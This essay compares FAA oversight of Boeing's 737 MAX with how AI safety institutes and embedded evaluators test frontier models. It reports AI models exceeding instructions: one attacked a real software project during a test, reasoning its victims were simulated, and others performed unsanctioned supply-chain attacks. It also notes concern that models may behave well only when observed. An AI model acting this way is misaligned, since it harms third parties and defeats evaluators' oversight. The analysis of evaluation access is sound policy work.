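Hours after the managers approved the redesign on 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed an FAA official asking to leave MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual and training material. Boeing told the agency that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign. In January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from a table of differences between the MAX and the older 737.

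Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator for the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

#### Who knew what

| Information | At Boeing | At the FAA before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS was on the MAX | Widely known | Certification staff knew, and Boeing had sometimes called it new |
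| It had gained power and worked at low speed | Programme leaders approved the change | Boeing says it told the agency several times, and FAA staff saw it on test flights, but the officials who approved the manual change did not know |
| It used one sensor | Engineers knew, but the chief project engineer says he did not | The certification papers would not have made this clear to technical staff |
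| A test pilot took over ten seconds to react | At least four delegated employees knew | No evidence that anyone was told |
| Faulty sensor data might affect it | A delegated employee raised this in 2016, and colleagues dismissed it | The employee did not tell the agency |

### What Boeing withheld and what the FAA failed to examine

The simulator result is the clearest case of information that stayed inside Boeing. The company mentioned it in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the House committee that it had no record of sharing any of these versions with the FAA, explaining that no rule required it to. The delegated employee's worry about faulty sensor data also stayed inside the company.

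Boeing also delayed telling the FAA about a faulty cockpit alert. Every MAX was supposed to alert the pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, after the FAA had certified the aircraft. A delegated employee agreed to put off the repair until 2020, and nobody told the FAA about the fault until after the first crash. By then Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Safety rules did not require the alert, but it was part of the design that the FAA had approved.

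In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the low-speed version of MCAS. According to the admission, the pilots learned of that version in November 2016 and did not correct what they had told the agency. In 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the pilot at the centre of the case, of fraud.

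The FAA had, or could have obtained, other information. Some of its staff had heard about MCAS, and some had watched the stronger version in flight. It could also have kept the approval of some safety assessments for itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the details were scattered across several documents and that different parts of the agency had received different pieces. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS. The review team believed that engineers who knew the full details would probably have asked for such a paper. It would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

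The FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation OIG. An internal FAA draft had also found gaps in what Boeing provided but no breach of the rules.

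Full access to Boeing's files might not have been enough. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the redesign but told investigators that he hadn't known that MCAS used a single sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the ten-second result. An FAA engineer would have had to piece together facts that Teal himself didn't know, and 24 engineers covering five families of aircraft had little time to do that.

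More information did not guarantee a tougher decision either. After the first crash, the FAA knew much more about MCAS. In December 2018, it estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not fixed. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months after that estimate.

The House committee blamed regulatory capture. Its best evidence, by Carpenter and Moss's test, concerns a different aircraft, the 787. FAA specialists objected to a change in its lightning protection, but their managers sided with Boeing and overruled them. With MCAS, the specialists mostly lacked the information they needed to object. Boeing deliberately planned to play down the software, but the FAA's decision to hand the safety assessments back to Boeing may also have reflected a shortage of engineers.

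### Pressure on delegated staff

Boeing surveyed its delegated staff in November 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest. More than 520 took part, and 39% of them said they had experienced undue pressure. Of that group, 80% said it had happened more than once. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But 29% were worried about the consequences of doing so.

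The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a finding. Employees cited heavy workloads, tight schedules and the conflict between their two roles, as well as pressure from colleagues. Employees who felt pressured may also have been more likely to respond. If the unit had 1,500 members in 2016, as it did in 2019, and only respondents had felt pressure, the share would fall to about 14%, which is still around 200 people representing the FAA inside Boeing.

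The House committee documented four instances in which delegated staff on the MAX failed to represent the FAA's interests. In each instance, someone did not pass on information that the FAA would have wanted, though not all of the instances broke the agency's rules.

FAA employees were under strain too. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff from February 2020, 49% of respondents doubted that anyone would address their safety concerns, 43% thought the FAA delegated too much, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues kept quiet. The FAA's funding protected the agency from Boeing, but managers who wanted to satisfy the company could still pressure engineers.

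Some of this influence persisted while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. These tests were supposed to check the assumption about reaction times that had proved wrong. The committee also found that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

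### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions answer particular failures in the MAX case.

| Failure on the MAX | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Boeing did not make clear how MCAS worked | Manufacturers of large airliners must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail |
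| Boeing did not update its papers after the redesign | Manufacturers must report later design changes and new safety information |
| Pilots did not know about MCAS | Manuals must describe such systems and explain what to do if they fail |
| Boeing assumed a four-second reaction | The FAA must check assumptions about pilots before it delegates findings on critical design features |
| Delegated staff felt pressure | The FAA must approve each member of the unit and provide advisers whom they can contact directly, and supervisors may not interfere with their work |

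A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Simulator training could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under its contract with Southwest. If the fine had been the only penalty, Boeing would have saved money by concealing the information even if it were certain to be caught, unless the FAA could prove hundreds of violations. The FAA's power to withhold a certificate is a far greater threat, and the two crashes cost Boeing many billions of dollars. But Boeing faced both of these risks before the law was passed, and they did not prevent the concealment.

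The ban on interference covers threats, and it also applies when a company gives delegated staff other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA, which was one of the complaints in Boeing's survey. Supervisors who interfere can face penalties themselves. In the earlier model, the approval and protection rules lower *p*, the chance that a delegated employee loses something because of an honest finding. They don't change *V*, because Boeing still pays the employee's whole salary.

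The disclosure rule also works only if the company understands its own product. It would almost certainly have required Boeing to tell the FAA about the stronger version of MCAS, and probably about the ten-second result. But Boeing never did a failure analysis after the redesign, so the rule could not have given the FAA one.

Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the inspector general thought much work remained. The inspector general's audit included 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. In mid-2026 the inspector general's office still listed two as open. One is to update the rule on changed designs, which had allowed the MAX to meet older standards. The other is to improve procedures, including keeping written records of approvals, in the group that had agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals.

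### The results since 2024

The law also set up an expert panel to examine how airliner manufacturers run their delegated units. The panel studied more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, interviewed over 250 people and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that they could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first. The panel also found a "disconnect" between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

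By then Boeing had had another serious accident. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Factory workers had removed the plug's four bolts to allow a repair and not put them back. Boeing had no record that anyone had opened the plug.

The accident was a failure of manufacturing, and the 2020 law deals mainly with design, so the accident is weak evidence that the disclosure rules had failed. But it does show a limit of relying on a firm's records. The FAA could not have found the missing bolts by reading the paperwork, because the workers had not created the record that would have prompted an inspection. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers,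 and said the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audits had contributed.

Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told Congress in 2024 that the agency had been too "hands off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The agency sent more inspectors into the factories, a step towards the resident inspectors who work at American nuclear plants. It also capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month, raising the cap to 42 in October 2025. The cap was a powerful sanction that cost the FAA's own budget nothing. In October 2024 the inspector general still judged the agency's methods for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems ineffective.

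In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, about 25 minutes of its 2024 revenue, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One violation closely resembled the problem in the 2016 survey. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Such interference had been illegal for about three years, so the law had not ended it, although the case may also mean that people had become more willing to report it.

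Two weeks later the FAA gave Boeing back a small part of its authority. The agency had been issuing every airworthiness certificate for new 737 MAX aircraft since 2019 and for new 787s since 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing's delegated staff and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch earlier stages of production. That is a sensible reason, because the finished cabin wall would have hidden the missing bolts from an inspector at the end of the line. Alternating weeks also offer a rough check on Boeing's staff. If they passed similar aircraft noticeably more often than the FAA did, the agency would have a reason to investigate, provided Boeing could not choose which aircraft came up in which week.

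### The case for delegation

The FAA would have to change greatly to do all of this work itself. In March 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year, which was about a tenth of the FAA's budget. The agency would also have to hire people who understood the newest aircraft designs, many of whom work for the manufacturers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate some of their work for this reason.

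Congress also favoured delegation. About three weeks before the first MAX crash, it passed a law directing the FAA to delegate fully the functions in a company's approved manual unless safety or the public interest required a limit. The agency's reliance on Boeing was therefore partly Congress's choice. In January 2020 an advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded that the delegation system was effective and should continue.

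Supporters also point to the safety record. The FAA has used private delegates for decades, and flying has become much safer in that time. In the five years before the review, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, accidents had killed one airline passenger in more than ten years.

This record makes it hard to argue that delegation is generally dangerous. But it can't show that delegation made flying safer, since engines, air traffic control and pilot training also improved. A low average crash rate can also hide a badly designed aircraft. The MAX had two fatal crashes in well under a million flights, when the expected number at the usual rate was less than 0.5. Both crashes happened abroad, so they didn't worsen the American figure.

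Few critics want the FAA to check everything, so the choice is also less stark than Elwell's estimate suggests. The technical review concluded that heavy delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA stays involved and supervises it properly. It recommended more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas, with enough experienced engineers to provide it. By Elwell's figures, each extra employee would cost about $180,000 a year. The FAA could have doubled the number of engineers in its Boeing office from 24 to 48 for around $4.3 million a year, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the cost of ending delegation. The engineers would still have needed Boeing to tell them that MCAS had changed, but the FAA would have had less reason to hand the safety assessments back to Boeing before anyone at the agency had understood them.

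## Government AI institutes that test models by developers' permission

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, but both need a developer's permission to see a new model before release. A developer that has shared one model can decline to share the next. Neither institute can block a release because of what it finds, whereas the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft until Boeing supplied the evidence it wanted.

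### What a tester needs before release

Pre-release access lets an outside tester use a model before the developer makes it public. It can range from a login to a copy of the model itself. A thorough test requires a working model, a version without safeguards, enough time, technical detail and the freedom to publish. The developer can restrict all of these.

A developer can give testers the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or let them send requests to a model on its own computers. Keeping the weights is much safer for the developer, but it also lets the company watch the tests. Some researchers feared that a company might use what it saw to make a model hide unsafe behaviour and pass, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In a compromise with the British institute, the developers agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not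 to ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models, and would replace dangerous questions with harmless ones that called for the same skills.

That bargain may be hard to repeat if testers get deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists activity logging among the measures that could make developers comfortable with giving outsiders access to sensitive systems. Developers who use these logs to detect misuse can also see from them what testers are looking for.

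The tester also needs a version without the safeguards that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. Suppose that a model without them does something dangerous in 20% of test runs, and that the safeguards stop 99% of these attempts. The behaviour then appears in only 0.2% of runs with safeguards. A tester with time for 200 of these runs has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and a tester with time for 1,000 has about a 14% chance. With ten runs of the version without safeguards, the chance is 11%.

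The numbers are invented, but a developer that offers extra weeks and leaves the safeguards on may be conceding very little. The hidden 20% matters because safeguards fail. TIME reported that the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's model Claude and found that users could routinely get around its safeguards.

Developers can easily withhold technical details because testers may not know they exist. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a lowest level of access, at which evaluators have little information and minimal time and can only send inputs and read outputs. It concludes that this supports no more than basic assurance. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, recommends that evaluators also receive the developer's standing instructions to the model, information about the model's training,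 the company's own test results, and any known weaknesses. If a developer withholds its test results, the institute is in roughly the same position as the FAA was when Boeing withheld its ten-second simulator result.

The institute also has to be able to publish its findings. A developer can ask it to remove trade secrets or to wait until after the launch, and both requests may be reasonable. But a warning that arrives after the launch can't influence the decision to release the model.

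### From a promise in Downing Street to signed agreements

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded all three to let a government task force test their latest models before release. TIME describes this as the first such agreement between a country and the leading developers. In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access". The two sides had negotiated that phrase but had not settled the technical details.

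The government then asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have asked. According to TIME, they thought it far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to risk losing access to the models. The developers' leverage therefore affected what the government requested, though not what it found, before the institute formally existed.

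At the AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, developers and governments agreed, again without binding anyone, that governments should help test new models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute the pre-release access it had asked for. Google DeepMind was an exception. TIME later reported that the institute had tested the company's Gemini Ultra model before release and found no significant new risks. The institute also tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their launches. It had examined 16 models by early 2025, but TIME could name only these three as having been tested before release.

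It would be hard to prove that any company had broken its word in the meantime, because the promise did not specify which models it covered, how early the institute would get them or in what form. This vagueness made it easy for companies to agree in 2023 and to delay in 2024.

The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Two months later, the president directed it in a memorandum to test new models for safety and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. The institute still needed the companies to supply the models.

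### The American arrangement in 2026

The American institute has changed its name twice since then. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It signed wider agreements with developers in May 2026. The White House then took a much larger part in deciding how the government tests models.

An executive order of 2 June called for a framework to test whether the most advanced American models could carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the White House had completed the framework by the deadline. Developers may choose whether to take part. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the government was also negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models.

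Accounts differ on how voluntary these arrangements are. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme that gives selected partners early use of powerful models for cybersecurity. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but people who had spoken to CNBC disagreed. A developer that needs official approval for its partners has a strong reason to agree when the same officials invite it to a voluntary test. The American centre may therefore get models that a body without such a government behind it would not.

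Outsiders can't judge the terms of the tests. The White House completed its testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for details, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

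The government has some reason to keep the test tasks in such a framework secret, because detailed hacking tests could help criminals and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them. It could still publish who takes part, how long the tests last, whether a developer can end them early, and who decides what to release afterwards. Without those terms, nobody outside can tell how much of the process the developers control.

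Hsiao (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The same Associated Press story, carried by PBS News, added that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department.

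The centre has lost much of its freedom to publish because of its own government. No developer appears to have asked for this, but a developer with an embarrassing result benefits when that result goes unpublished. The tests may still lead to repairs if the centre privately tells the company and the White House what it found, but the public has no way to know whether they do.

The latest agreement, a White House accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September, leaves more of the checking to the companies. In December they agreed on dates for its commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January it is to have minimum internal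 standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment to "hire" an auditor seems to mean that each company will choose and pay its own, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat before the trial.

### The models withheld from Britain in autumn 2026

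On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners in its cybersecurity programme. The British institute had not tested it. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

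On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises reports that the institute would not get to test these models either.

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report the next day. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and one other person, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle (2026). The administration official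 said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but had said at the launch of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners.

The request did not shut the institute out entirely. On 28 September it published a test of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out before the public release with the model's cyber safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) doesn't give the date of the test, so it may have come before the request or after an American review. A rule that American agencies go first still allows a British test if there is time for both. If a developer has a finished model three weeks before launch, a two-week American review leaves the British institute one week, and a three-week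 review leaves it no time.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and that developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters' story on the report, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), included no immediate comment from President Trump's representatives or the companies. The institute has continued to get unusual access since then. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of OpenAI's newer model with its cyber safeguards disabled, but does not specify whether the tests took place before the model's release.

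#### Permission from two parties

For three years, the obvious risk to the British institute had been that a developer would lose patience with it and end its access. In September, that access also depended on permission from the US government, which the institute had been running joint tests with but could not influence. Britain had protected the institute's budget from the developers, but the US government could still block its access to models.

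The White House appears to have achieved this with an informal request. Companies had reason to comply. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which in effect barred foreign users from them, and a developer that refused a request might expect a formal order next time. The White House and the developers had little to lose except an ally's goodwill and some unfavourable press. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 became news within about a week.

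The official told Politico that the US government wanted to go first so it could make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That concern was reasonable, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is a threat to anyone who hasn't yet fixed them. But the institute is a government body that specialises in testing dangerous capabilities, so it is one of the safer places to send such a model. A second team may also find problems the first one missed, and those findings are most useful before launch.

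Nothing suggests that the White House or the companies were punishing the institute for a finding. The official's explanation fits the facts better than retaliation by Anthropic, because it also covers OpenAI and Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from foreign organisations in general. The suspicion of retaliation would rest on timing, since an accident had happened during the institute's tests of an earlier Mythos model in July, weeks before Anthropic held back the next one. Like the vote to abolish the PCAOB, the episode threatened the overseer without necessarily giving it a reason to soften its reports. The institute would have such a reason if a government used access as a bargaining chip, for example in a trade dispute, and British ministers worried that a critical report would spoil the negotiations.

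### Have the institutes softened their findings?

The British institute has a motive to soften its findings. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that it wanted to preserve its relationships with developers, and that this was hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime". British ministers also want AI companies to invest in the country, so a developer unhappy with the institute could complain to the government. TIME found that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often did not publish its results or reveal whether companies had acted on them.

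Nobody has produced an example of the institute changing or suppressing a finding to please a developer, and its most awkward recent publication is evidence against such influence. In July 2026, an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, attacked a real software project during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, although its instructions did not cover real targets. The attack caused no harm. The institute published an account of the model's part in the incident on 23 October, less than two weeks after it had reportedly regained its early access to American models (AISI, 2026).

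For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. They found similar problems in other companies' models but considered them particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They advised evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence against a model even when its reasoning shows that it suspects a simulation, so developers could not use that suspicion to excuse the behaviour.

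Anthropic also carried out its own analysis. Both it and the institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, which could be because training had improved or because the models had noticed that someone was evaluating them. The answer matters commercially because Anthropic could use improved training as a selling point, but not good behavior that appears only under observation. An institute that put its relationship with Anthropic first could have chosen not to raise the question.

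This is good evidence, but it is weakened because publishing served the institute's interests as well as the public's. The accident was also the institute's own failure, because its test environment had let a model reach people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. The institute had already published a report on the incident and had to explain itself. Publishing an investigation of the model's behaviour let it share the blame with Anthropic.

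The GPT-6 Astra report doesn't have this problem, because the institute was testing the model in a fully simulated environment, where nothing had gone wrong that it needed to explain. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks beyond its instructions at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, a finding OpenAI had made possible by switching off the safeguards. Four days before the institute published this, Politico had reported that its access to OpenAI's new models was in doubt, so any fear of losing OpenAI's cooperation did not stop it from publishing.

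Both findings were serious, though. As in the earlier model, leverage is more likely to suppress a doubtful early sign than a serious finding. An example would be a result that appeared in one set of tests but not the next. Readers of published reports can't see those cases. The institute could make them easier to study by publishing a list of every pre-release test it runs, with the developer's name and the date, and marking those whose results it keeps confidential. If it kept results confidential much more often for the developers most likely to withdraw access, that would be a reason to worry.

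### Who runs the models in joint tests

An institute can also depend on other institutes. Ten belong to an international network that has published three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. Adan and colleagues categorized what each member did in each exercise. This produced 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the third.

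The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the languages exercise, for example, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for annotators. Other members differed in how much they could do themselves. Australia ran independent tests in both later exercises. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests, or variations on them, in the third. There is no documented case of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise.

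Poverty alone doesn't explain the division of work. Canadian staff translated and annotated test material and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenyan staff did for Kiswahili. In the exercise on agents, four institutes that were not leading it contributed substantially to the design, and Kenya's was the only one of the four that did not run models.

Someone who receives another institute's outputs can interpret them but can't change a prompt, repeat a strange result or follow it up. In the third exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya's staff, who could judge the Kiswahili answers, did not control the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of labour caused the errors. The published records also don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Having one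 team run everything on one system is often efficient.

As a leader of joint exercises, Britain has been on the favourable side of this division. A permanent rule that American agencies test first would move it some way towards Kenya's position. If the Americans ran the tests and passed on their results, the British institute would have information about new models but would depend on the Americans' choice of what to test.

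### The case for voluntary access

Testing by permission began quickly. Sunak's task force was about a month old when three companies agreed to let it test their models, and the institute had tested one of Google's most advanced models within a year. Legislation was much slower. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models before it won the 2024 election, but none had reached Parliament by January 2025. If the institute had waited for a legal right to test models, it would have spent those years without models to practise on and might have struggled to recruit the researchers it hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

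Cooperation can also give an institute more than a legal demand would. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work. It used this access to find weaknesses for the companies to fix. A law can require a company to hand over documents, but it can't easily make an engineer explain which ones matter. Companies that expect a dispute are also likely to send lawyers to the meetings. And a voluntary arrangement can change as fast as the technology, whereas a statute written for chatbots might not mention the tools and permissions an AI agent needs for a realistic test.

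The companies also benefit from this testing. The British institute provides skilled attackers at taxpayers' expense, and they may find weaknesses before launch that criminals would otherwise find later. This helps explain why developers cooperate so closely on safeguards. Cooperation will probably be weakest on tests that might delay a profitable release or cast doubt on a developer's safety claims, because the developer has much less to gain from them. Those are also the tests that the public most needs someone other than the developer to carry out.

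Trust can also weaken oversight, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The AI institutes are less close to developers than the FAA was to Boeing, and they don't let developers' staff make findings on their behalf. But to keep the companies friendly, officials stopped asking for model weights, which was a small concession. The weights would have been of little use to them at the time, though, and Irving told TIME that the institute would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

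Voluntary testing also covers only the developers who volunteer. When a company that has cooperated before withholds a model, as Anthropic did in September, journalists notice and the company faces some criticism. A developer that has never agreed to any tests attracts no such attention, though it may have the most to hide. The main argument for the bills that would compel access is that they would cover such developers.

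## Private evaluators working inside AI companies

Britain's institute kept its budget when it stopped receiving American models. But private evaluators have to secure both money and access themselves, and the companies they examine can offer or withhold either. Since autumn 2026, a few have also become embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems and staff.

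Evaluators had asked for this because tests of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. One of its examples is a 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble began much earlier in development than outsiders usually get a model to test.

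### Who pays private evaluators

A private evaluator can take money from the developer, rely on donations while using the developer's models for free, or work for a government. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the first arrangement. OpenAI offered all its outside assessors compensation, either direct payment or subsidised use of its models, and some declined. Payment never depended on the result, but OpenAI still decided which assessors to invite back, much as bond issuers decide which rating agencies to hire again.

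METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI systems, is funded mainly by donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. This second rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since Anthropic's recent IPO has presumably enriched many people who care about this kind of work. Still, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

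METR also gets some of its money from governments. The UK AI Security Institute is among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Governments don't sell AI models, so they have less reason to want a reassuring answer than AI companies do, though they may hope to attract investment from those companies.

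METR does accept one valuable thing from developers: large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR could still buy tokens for released models, as anyone can. Suppose that testing one model costs $250,000 at public prices, a figure invented for illustration, and that METR tests 20 a year. The bill would be $5 million. METR raised $71 million in half a year, so it could probably afford that.

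Donors cannot, however, buy METR access to unreleased models, which have no public price, or to the training records that show how a model came to behave as it does. The free tokens therefore matter less than the access the same companies provide. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early work with developers as informal pilots, for which the companies gave it non-public access and compute credits. It also called for formal arrangements with commitments on access, which would have made that kind of help harder to withdraw.

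In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic defines independent evaluators as those who hold no shares in the firm they examine and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting the financial condition. But anyone who works in a developer's office, on its computers and with its unreleased models depends on it operationally, whoever their donors are.

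### From promises to agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators with access like an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House accord of 29 September. The accord includes a pledge on outside auditors, but a company could keep that pledge while giving them far less access than an employee has.

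Anthropic moved first. It announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September, and on 15 October it said that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes three levels that Anthropic has defined for evaluators:

1. The evaluator gets what Anthropic thinks it needs for a narrow question, and publishes only with the company's approval.
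2. The evaluator sees more and needs no approval. Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories, and the evaluator can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.
3. The evaluator has the same publication rights and sees roughly what an employee would.

METR is the only evaluator at the third level. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six of its staff work in Anthropic's offices. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team but excludes customer data, legally privileged material, the design of the models and a few other things. Anthropic's reasons for withholding the design are that evaluators also work for its rivals and could leak it by accident, and that the design rarely matters to a risk assessment. The six are also kept separate from their METR colleagues.

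OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
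| Questions | METR can analyse risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Agreed scope: models, alignment, safeguards | Four agreed areas, all on whether models subvert control | METR sets priorities within one training run | Agreed scope: OpenAI's own alignment tests | Agreed scope: monitoring and debugging of training |
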